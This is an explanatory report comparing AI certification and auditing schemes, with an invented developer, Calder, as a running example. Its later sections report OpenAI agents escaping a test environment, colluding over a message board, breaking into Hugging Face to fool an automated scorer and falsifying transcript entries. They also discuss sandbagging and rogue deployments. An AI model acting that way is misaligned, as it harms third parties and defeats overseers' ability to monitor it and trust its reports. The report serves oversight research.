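A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a *surveillance* visit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of its decision to certify, and reviews the whole management system again before the certificate expires. Surveillance visits can be narrower than the original review, but they must cover the company's internal audits, complaint handling, any changes and its response to earlier nonconformities. If the team leader's conclusion is positive and no major problem has come up, the certifier can keep the certificate in force without a separate decision.

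Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for example, announced in November 2024 that it had been certified for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A year later, its first surveillance visit ended with no findings. This is evidence that the management system was working in the areas the certifier sampled, but it does not establish that Bedrock's models had produced no harmful output.

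An AI developer can change a lot between yearly visits. Calder must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes. A new model is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. ISO/IEC 42006 also calls for certifiers to adapt their surveillance to AI risks.

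Certifiers can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension, but they must tell clients beforehand under what conditions they would do so. If Calder persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the regular visits, the certifier suspends the certificate. If Calder does not resolve the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

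Outsiders learn little of this. The certifier gives Calder the report but keeps ownership of it and treats its contents as confidential. The accreditation body may see the report when it assesses the certifier. Anyone else can ask whether Calder's certificate is valid and which standard and scope it covers. In exceptional cases, Calder can have even that information restricted. A competitor with ten minor nonconformities would hold the same certificate as one with none.

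### What OpenAI's certificate covers

According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the company's ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", and OpenAI's roles are AI producer and AI provider.

This is much broader than the scope of ANS's certificate. It includes models as well as products, and the producer role covers design, development and testing. But "consumer and business" might exclude a research model that OpenAI never intends to sell. The description also omits the role of AI user, which OpenAI arguably has when its own engineers work with an unreleased model. A reviewer could still examine that use as part of development, so it is unclear from the description alone whether a lapse like Calder's would fall within the scope.

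The statement of applicability might answer these questions. ServiceNow gives the version and date of its statement alongside its scope, while OpenAI's sentence includes neither. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the security and privacy standards that apply to each product, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

Under the rules described above, OpenAI's certifier would have read the company's policies and risk assessments, interviewed staff and checked a sample of records. It did not have to test whether a model could be made to deceive a user or help with a cyberattack. OpenAI may well have run such tests itself, and the certifier could then check that the company had a procedure for them, followed it and recorded the results. The certifier would not need to decide whether the results were good enough for release,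 because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on a model's capabilities.

The certificate has no place for such results either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 require it to give the company's name, the scope, the dates, the standard and the version of the statement of applicability. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, shows most of these items on one page, with an expiry date three years after the date of issue. A certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. Companies may not use a certifier's management-system mark in a way that suggests a product conforms.

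In announcing its certificate, Anthropic (2025) described it as independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for managing risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. The certificate supports the claim that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but only the test results could show whether its models behaved as intended.

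Anthropic named its certifier, Schellman, and the US body that accredits Schellman, and said it had made the certificate available on its Trust Center. But the Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives only the standard and a date, not the scope. Schellman issued the certificate about six months before ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the final rules for AI certifiers.

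### Certifying a product or system

ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for certifiers of products, processes and services. A product certifier also reviews evidence and has someone who was not involved in the evaluation decide whether to certify, but it normally needs evidence about the product itself. For an electric kettle, a laboratory might test several samples for the risk of electric shock. The certifier may later take more samples from the factory or from shops to check that the manufacturer is still making the same kettle.

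Every copy of an AI model is identical, so a tester needs only one, but the model's behaviour depends on what people ask it to do. The tester therefore has to sample tasks and situations instead of copies, and may miss the ones in which the model is dangerous. An update can also turn the model into a different product, so the certificate has to specify the version it covers or set rules for changes.

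Malta's programme, which Cihon and colleagues reviewed, shows what certifying an AI system could involve. It certifies a system for one particular use. In most cases the system must include a software "harness" that controls how it handles specified failures, and a "forensic node", physically located in Malta, that logs its activity. A government authority reviews the application and an accredited auditor confirms the result. The design seems promising because the log would give investigators evidence of how the system behaved, but no one had applied when they wrote in 2021.

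According to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier can also use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificate in its own assessment, so it doesn't have to retest procedures that both assessments cover. But the certificate can't replace a product test that nobody has carried out.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act uses both approaches for high-risk systems. In most of the listed areas, providers assess their own systems under Annex VI. They check that their quality-management system meets the Act's requirements, compare the AI system's technical documentation with the rules for high-risk AI, and verify that their development process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

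Biometric systems, such as software that picks out a wanted face in a crowd, are the exception. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. The only standard the Commission had cited by late October 2026 does not cover accuracy, human oversight and some other requirements. Unless further standards or common specifications fill these gaps before December 2027, these providers will need an outside assessment. A notified body normally carries it out, but a public market surveillance authority does so if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

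Annex VII describes that assessment. The notified body examines the provider's quality-management system, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier would, and also examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Its powers increase as it needs more evidence:

- It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for its task.
- It can require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
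- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- It can have access to the model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary, it makes a reasoned request, and all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

Suppose a provider reports that its face-recognition software is 99% accurate. The notified body looks at the test data and finds very few photographs of older women. It can ask for a new test on a more varied set of faces, and run one itself if the provider's answer is unconvincing. It can demand the model's parameters only if that and other reasonable checks don't resolve the question. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could notice the same gap in the data, but has no comparable legal right to investigate it.

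If the system fails the assessment, the notified body refuses the certificate and gives the provider detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates for systems in listed areas last up to four years, and the provider can apply to renew them. While a certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

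For AI in products such as medical devices, the AI assessment is part of the assessment that product-safety law already requires, and the assessor also gains Annex VII's powers over data, tests and models. Even the most capable general-purpose models do not need a certificate from a notified body before release. Annex VII becomes relevant if someone builds such a model into a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment.

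The usefulness of these powers depends on the organisations that hold them. When the Commission first proposed to rely on existing notified bodies, Cihon and colleagues warned that these bodies lacked expertise and capacity in AI, and that companies might obtain certificates without really meeting the criteria. Member states have to designate notified bodies for the Act, and a body's experience with other products does not by itself qualify it to assess AI. The Commission lists designated bodies and their tasks in a public database called NANDO.

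### AIUC-1 and repeated tests of AI agents

Some private programmes combine a review of company procedures with tests of an AI system. One example is AIUC-1, a standard for *AI agents*, which can use software tools and carry out tasks with limited supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025.

The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review a company's operational controls every year, and technical tests take place at least quarterly.

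According to Schellman, AIUC first helps the company fill gaps in its policies, practices and technical safeguards. AIUC then tests the company's AI agent in production with simulated attacks, looking for leaked data, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools and other failures. Finally, an independent assessor such as Schellman examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the AIUC-1 standard. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 assessor, says that assessors must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified.

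This testing is much closer to a search for unsafe behaviour than anything ISO/IEC 42001 requires. If an agent sends a customer's records to a stranger during a test, the tester has direct evidence of a failure, however good the company's procedures look. The quarterly schedule is also closer to the continuous checking that Cihon and colleagues recommend. It still leaves gaps, because a company that updates its agent weekly could release about a dozen versions between tests.

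This division of work may make the assessment less independent. AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it and runs the tests, whose results the assessor partly relies on. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise the company. But AIUC has an interest in the success of the companies it has helped, and may find it harder to look for weaknesses in safeguards it helped design. Cihon and colleagues had a related worry about the Danish label, where one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits.

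Other certifiers now offer AIUC-1, including BSI, which calls its version the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. One holder is Fieldguide (2026), which makes an AI platform for audit and advisory firms and announced its certification in May 2026. Such a certificate covers an agent in a particular product. If the agent runs on another developer's model, the tests show how that model behaved with Fieldguide's instructions, tools and safeguards. The same model could behave differently in another company's product.

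## How an auditor looks for unsafe behaviour

An auditor usually starts with a claim that may be false or a danger that may exist, then works out what evidence would settle the question. Calder, the invented developer, claims in its safety policy that it tests every model before any use. An auditor who doubts the claim could ask for records that Calder keeps for other reasons, such as server logs showing which models ran. If a model appears in the logs but not in Calder's records of completed tests, the auditor has a lead to investigate.

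An auditor who finds a problem in a sample can look beyond it. If a random check of ten of Calder's 40 model versions turns up one that nobody tested in advance, the auditor can check the remaining 30, interview the engineers and examine what the untested model did. The report should state how confident the auditor is in the conclusion and what the audit did not cover, such as logs from one server that Calder refused to hand over.

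An auditor can do all this only if a contract or a law allows it, and many auditors have narrower powers.

### Governance, empirical and technical audits

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), divides audits into governance, empirical and technical ones, a scheme that Bova and colleagues use. The UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the forum.

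A *governance audit* assesses whether an organisation has the right policies and has followed them. It is the kind of audit most like certification, but it can go further than checking documents, for example by examining whether the people who supervise an AI system scrutinise its recommendations or just accept them.

An *empirical audit* measures what a system does by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for instance, created online profiles that looked like children's and recorded whether they received gambling advertisements. This method can work without the company's cooperation, but it usually doesn't show why a problem exists. An empirical auditor at Calder would give the model cyberattack tasks and count how many it completed.

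A *technical audit* examines the data, code and methods inside the system. It might trace the result of Calder's cyberattack test to the training data or a faulty safeguard. Inspecting an algorithm can also expose what users would struggle to see from outside. When Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago, it found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid higher commissions.

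Governance audits can uncover danger even though they rely mostly on documents. For example, a governance auditor who compares Calder's server logs with its test file could find an untested model that would have behaved well in an empirical audit. The kind of evidence therefore does not determine how far an auditor can pursue a suspicion.

Auditors, like certifiers, depend on standards. People the UK regulators consulted said that without agreed standards, auditors can offer advice but no assurance. The regulators add that no audit can test every possible input, and that its results may soon be out of date because some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily.

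### What an audit of a frontier developer would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for auditing leading AI developers, and it draws on all these kinds of evidence. Auditors would verify a developer's claims, compare its practices with relevant standards, and look for four types of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

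Auditors would need access to much that companies keep secret, such as models' inner workings, records of how they use their computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, a company could let a few auditors study sensitive material on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The plan covers whole companies because of what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which could occur at Calder:

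- The auditor examines the public product, while a riskier internal model has more freedom to act.
- The auditor tests the right model, but Calder later gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
- The model refuses dangerous requests in a chat, but causes harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could copy the model from Calder's research servers and run it without any safeguards.

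A company might refuse access to avoid an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal against the company if it lacks a good justification, as financial auditors do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a similar penalty in its prototype assurance report. The lowest of its four ratings means that the auditor did not have enough access, and a system receives that rating overall if insufficient access leaves even one subcategory unassessed. Under the rules for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a certifier that lacks essential information postpones the review, and outsiders may never learn why there is no certificate.

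### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The cost and readiness figures in the table are their own estimates from January 2026, and they stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
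| 2: moderate assurance | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

At level 1, auditors test one AI system through its *API*, the interface other software uses to access it. They can try several versions, switch some safety filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. They also receive some internal documents and interview a few key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, as well as obvious inconsistencies between a company's policies and its documents.

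But level 1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. They would probably accept Calder's own list of its models and miss the untested one. A suitable conclusion would be narrow, for example that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count such a short engagement as an audit.

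Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have partial access to the inside of the model, samples of its training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocated its computing power. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they are studying is the one customers use. They also look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

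This is enough to uncover negligence, selective reporting of good results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine. If they examined the three weeks in question, the computing records could well expose Calder's untested model. However, level 2 auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

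At level 3, auditors have full access to all the company's models and can examine any system, process or decision. Several accredited auditors follow the company for years, read its internal messages about safety, and are paid by a source other than the company. They should detect most concealment, including any major undisclosed training run. They could still miss a deception if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded.

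At Level 4, auditors assume that a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Their methods resemble those for verifying arms-control treaties, with unannounced inspections, separate teams of auditors, logs that reveal tampering, and physical tests that destroy some of the hardware. Auditors should then be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs. Even this level offers no absolute guarantee, because a company could invent a new method of evasion or exploit an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs.

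### Whether practice has moved past level 1

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. The clearest sign of progress since then is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

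METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made one that was very hard to stop. The assessment went beyond a typical level 1 audit because METR looked at companies' internal use of AI as well as individual models, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

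The pilot still falls short of level 2 in some respects. METR relied partly on the companies' own accounts of their monitoring. It let them remove confidential details, and any company could leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and it does not assign the work an AAL.

By October, level 2 audits still seem to have been mostly a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of audits at level 2 and above as the most expansive called for in any literature its authors know of. It contrasts this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the code, the development process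 or the people who built the system. No published assessment from 2026 appears to have reached level 3 or 4.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, soon after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, the AI safety organisation METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to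 study this incident. The two organisations published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, listed in Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026). The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

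OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training or the later stages of a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR had previously argued that investigators in such an inquiry should look for a broader pattern of similar incidents and examine how the behaviour arose in training, but this inquiry covered neither.

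**Access.** Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 *transcripts*, which record what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

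The investigators widened their sample. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts they already had. To test whether they had enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

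A certifier that checks a sample of records could use the same technique to find what the sample omits. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check could not have detected alterations made consistently to both. The investigators noticed no sign of such alterations.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

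The investigators also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the falsification was aimed at deceiving the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. This is an unusual problem for an auditor, because the agents under investigation had tampered with the evidence, even though the company appears to have handed it over honestly.

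**Cost.** METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models. That figure excludes the investigators' time, yet it already falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the analysis also ran on a model from the same family as those in the attack. OpenAI's support may affect more than the budget, since METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

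The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they could not rule out that the assistants had lied or had described the attackers too charitably.

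OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The investigators were more positive about OpenAI, which shared more data than it had first planned.

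The inquiry therefore had much of what distinguishes auditing, since the investigators asked for more evidence, tested their own sample and explained how far readers should trust the results. But OpenAI had already disclosed the intrusion, so the investigators were explaining known unsafe behaviour. The case gives little indication of an auditor's *detection rate*, the probability that an assessor reveals unsafe conduct where it exists. Estimating that would require cases in which nobody had reported a problem beforehand.

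### Financial auditors and fraud

Financial auditing is much older, and its practitioners have long denied that finding fraud is their main task. The classic authority is the English Court of Appeal's 1896 decision about the Kingston Cotton Mill Company. The manager had exaggerated the company's stocks of cotton and yarn for years, so the company looked profitable and paid dividends it could not afford. The auditors had accepted his signed figures. If they had added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the sales, they would have seen that the closing figure was suspiciously high.

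The court decided that the auditors had not been negligent. They could rely on a trusted employee as long as nothing aroused their suspicion. Lord Justice Lopes famously called an auditor a watchdog but not a bloodhound, meaning that auditors do not have to work like detectives. He added that an auditor who finds something suspicious should investigate it thoroughly.

A level 1 auditor who accepts Calder's list of models is in much the same position. Checking server logs against a test file is similar to the comparison the mill's auditors failed to make, because in both cases one set of a company's records can show that another is wrong.

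Many investors nevertheless expect auditors to catch fraud. The *expectation gap* is the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors do or accept as their duty. Some of the gap arises because people expect the impossible, but the rules may also require too little of auditors, and auditors may fail to meet them. Explaining audits better would help only with the first problem.

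Standard-setters have responded mainly by asking auditors to do more. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has revised ISA 240, its standard on fraud. According to IAASB (2025), the revised standard requires auditors to apply a "fraud lens" when they assess risks, follow clearer rules when they suspect fraud, and report more openly. It applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027. *ISA (UK) 240*, from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has the same starting date.

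IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that, under the revised standard, preventing and detecting fraud is still primarily the job of a company's managers and the people who oversee them. The auditor must obtain *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that fraud has not made the accounts materially wrong. A theft too small to mislead investors may fall outside that duty.

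The record suggests that financial auditors are not often the first to find fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation itself, detected another 15%. External auditors detected only 2%, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts. Even if all of those detections were at externally audited organisations, external auditors found only about 2.4% of the frauds there.

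That figure is not a detection rate, because the survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. A colleague or an internal auditor may also report a fraud before the external auditor's yearly visit. The median loss was $104,000, which would not materially affect the accounts of a large company. Some people may not commit fraud because they expect an audit. The frauds that external auditors found had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by tips.

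The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because most of these frauds were thefts from the company, whereas an AI auditor may face a company that misleads outsiders. The closer parallel is false accounting, which occurred in 6% of the cases and had a median loss of $1 million. An AI auditor can also test a suspect model directly, while a financial auditor has no equivalent test for a dishonest manager. Even so, an engineer at Calder would probably know about the untested model long before any auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and even rewards for whistleblowers as part of auditing at the highest levels.

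### How far detection separates auditing from certification

Bova and colleagues find it more natural to think of auditors as detecting unsafe behaviour. This fits the auditors that Brundage and colleagues would like to create, but it fits financial auditors less well. ACFE observes that common controls such as external audits usually have other objectives besides preventing and detecting fraud, and Bova and colleagues suggest something similar about certifiers. If auditors had to make detection their main goal, many established auditors would not qualify.

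Auditors do not always have better detection methods than certifiers. A level 1 auditor tests a model for dangerous abilities but largely accepts what the company says about its other models. A notified body under the EU's AI Act can demand training data and run its own tests before it issues a certificate, and the AIUC-1 scheme for AI agents requires new technical tests every quarter. Either could find a fault in a particular product that a short audit would miss. The gap is much wider between a level 2 audit and ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which does not require the certifier to test a model at all.

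Certifiers and auditors differ most clearly when they suspect something that the standard does not cover. A certifier cannot record it as a nonconformity, but an auditor with a broad enough contract can ask for Calder's server logs, report what it finds in them, and disclose any refusal to provide them. An auditor whose contract covers only the public product may be no freer than the certifier. A government that wants to detect unsafe behaviour therefore has to check the terms of the contract as well as whether the work is called an audit.

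## Hard cases between certification and auditing

The table compares standard-setting, certification and auditing in their typical forms. An assessor's *scope* is the part of a company or product that the assessor has agreed to examine.

| | Standard-setting | Certification | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What should companies do? | Does this company or product meet the standard? | Is the company's claim true, and is anything unsafe happening? |
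| Source of criteria | A committee, sometimes at a government's request | A published standard | Laws, standards, the company's own promises or the auditor's own criteria |
| Choice of evidence | The committee examines no company, but can specify what evidence others should look for | The certifier chooses, within the standard and the scope | The auditor chooses, within a contract or law |
| Timing | Before any assessment | Before the certificate, then at regular intervals | At any agreed time, sometimes after an incident |
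| Form of result | A document of requirements | A certificate, or none | A report of findings, ideally with a level of confidence |
| Audience | Companies and their assessors | Customers and the public, who see only the certificate | Whoever commissioned the audit, and sometimes a regulator or the public |
| Duty to report what lies outside the scope | None | Very limited: the certifier must tell the client about an immediate danger | Whatever the contract or law requires |

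Several recent American arrangements combine features of certification and auditing. Their names don't reliably indicate what the assessor does, so readers need to check whether each one requires the assessor to look for unsafe conduct and whether the government would learn of any that is found.

### SOC 2, an opinion that looks like a certificate

In a SOC 2 examination, an outside firm issues an opinion on a software company's safeguards rather than a certificate. The examination looks like certification to many customers because the company hires the firm, the firm compares the safeguards with published criteria, and the company advertises the outcome.

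The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Licensed accountants use them to assess a company's *controls*, the rules and safeguards that protect its information systems. A comment letter published by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, lists the five subjects a SOC 2 report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

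The company writes a description of its system, and the accountant then examines whether the description is fair and whether the controls meet the criteria. In one such report, the accountant examined the software company OneMeta's description of its Verbum Suite for August to October 2024. The report ends with the managers' responses to the *exceptions*, the problems found by the accountant's tests. A customer who reads it can see what went wrong and how the company explained it, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show.

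According to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a vendor's guide, a Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether controls were suitably designed at one point in time, while a Type 2 report gives an opinion on whether they worked over three to twelve months. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, requires two managers to approve any copy of its newest model, and an engineer copies the model without approval in the second month of the period a Type 2 report covers. A Type 1 examination would not be designed to find that copy, but a Type 2 examination might find it if the accountant's sample included it.

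SOC 2 resembles auditing in that the accountant tests a company's claims about itself and reports failures. The accountant's use of judgement does not distinguish SOC 2 from certification, because certifiers use judgement too. A 2026 report on the outsourcing firm Fino Partners explains that the choice of procedures depends on the accountant's judgement, including an assessment of the risk that the controls did not work. A certifier similarly uses judgement when it decides which records to sample.

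In other ways SOC 2 is closer to certification. The criteria are public and fixed in advance, and the company asks for the examination because its customers want one. The Fino Partners opinion applies "in all material respects", which leaves room for smaller failures, much as a certifier can issue a certificate while minor nonconformities remain open. Nexurion describes SOC 2 as "an attestation, not a certification". ISO defines certification as attestation by a third party, so the contrast makes little sense in ISO's vocabulary. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, and the practical difference is that the company's customers receive a report to read instead of a status to check.

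A SOC 2 accountant does not have to look for unsafe behaviour by an AI model. The examination could reveal that someone at Calder copied a model without approval, because that is a security failure, but it might not reveal that the model can carry out cyberattacks. It might also miss the three weeks in which Calder's engineers used an untested model, unless the testing rule was among the controls examined. The accountant addresses the report to the company, as in OneMeta's case, not to a regulator.

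The company's control over its own description could be a weakness, but the AICPA limits that control by publishing criteria for what a description must contain. It is now revising both these criteria and its separate criteria for controls. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) covers the consultation on the description criteria, and *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) covers the consultation on the criteria for controls. The AICPA acts as a standards body when it sets these criteria, but it also represents the accountants who carry out the examinations.

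### SOC 2 together with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA also became a partner in a certification scheme. It joined with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, to offer a review of the business risks of AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

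Bramwell calls it an "assurance certification", which conflates two functions. Desai (2026) describes it more clearly in *Schellman CEO* as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments.

Pairing AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination reverses the division of work that Bova and colleagues find natural, in which the auditor does the detecting. The SOC 2 examination is more like an audit, but the accountant checks controls, while AIUC-1 testers attack the agent to see whether it misbehaves. Suppose a hostile prompt can make an agent email one customer's records to another. An AIUC-1 tester might find this by trying it, while the SOC 2 accountant might only confirm that the company has a procedure for restricting access to records and that staff followed it in the sampled cases.

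The accountant is better placed to find past failures. If staff ignored the procedure for a month and then resumed it, a test of the agent today would probably show nothing wrong, but the records for that month might reveal the lapse. The two methods therefore complement each other, but their results go to different readers in different forms, so a customer who sees only the AIUC-1 certificate will not learn about any exceptions in the SOC 2 report.

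The same firm can both audit and certify. Schellman, an accounting firm, issues SOC reports and ISO certificates. Sensiba gained accreditation in May 2025 to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and the same practice handles its SOC 2 work. Whether such a firm is acting as an auditor or a certifier depends on the job, so knowing its name or profession does not help a regulator much.

Accounting firms can also obtain certificates for their own AI systems. CFO Dive reports that KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for a voice agent that interviews its staff to gather their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but added that it does not eliminate risks. Neither the certificate nor a SOC 2 report is a means of informing the government, and the announced pairing of the two does not appear to change that.

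### How California's SB 813 changed from certification to auditing

California's SB 813 started close to certification and ended closer to auditing. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of the bill's successive versions. In an early one, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications, and to decertify any that did not meet their requirements. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption.

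Lawmakers removed both the certificates and the presumption. The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs). It defines an IVO as an "AI auditor" that a state agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable metrics and methods. A "covered AI audit" is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

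That definition can cover much of what happens inside a frontier developer, even though it reads like a compliance check. Another Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a framework for managing risks. Suppose Calder is such a developer and promises in its framework to test every model before any use. Breaking that promise could violate state law. An IVO that audited the controls behind the promise would have a reason to compare the server logs with the test records, and could find the untested model. If Calder had promised tests only before public release, the same three weeks might not break any rule the IVO was checking.

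The IVO's function is therefore a limited form of auditing. SB 813 does not require an IVO to search for dangers that state law does not cover, and it gives the IVO no right to see a company's records. The company and the IVO would have to agree on access.

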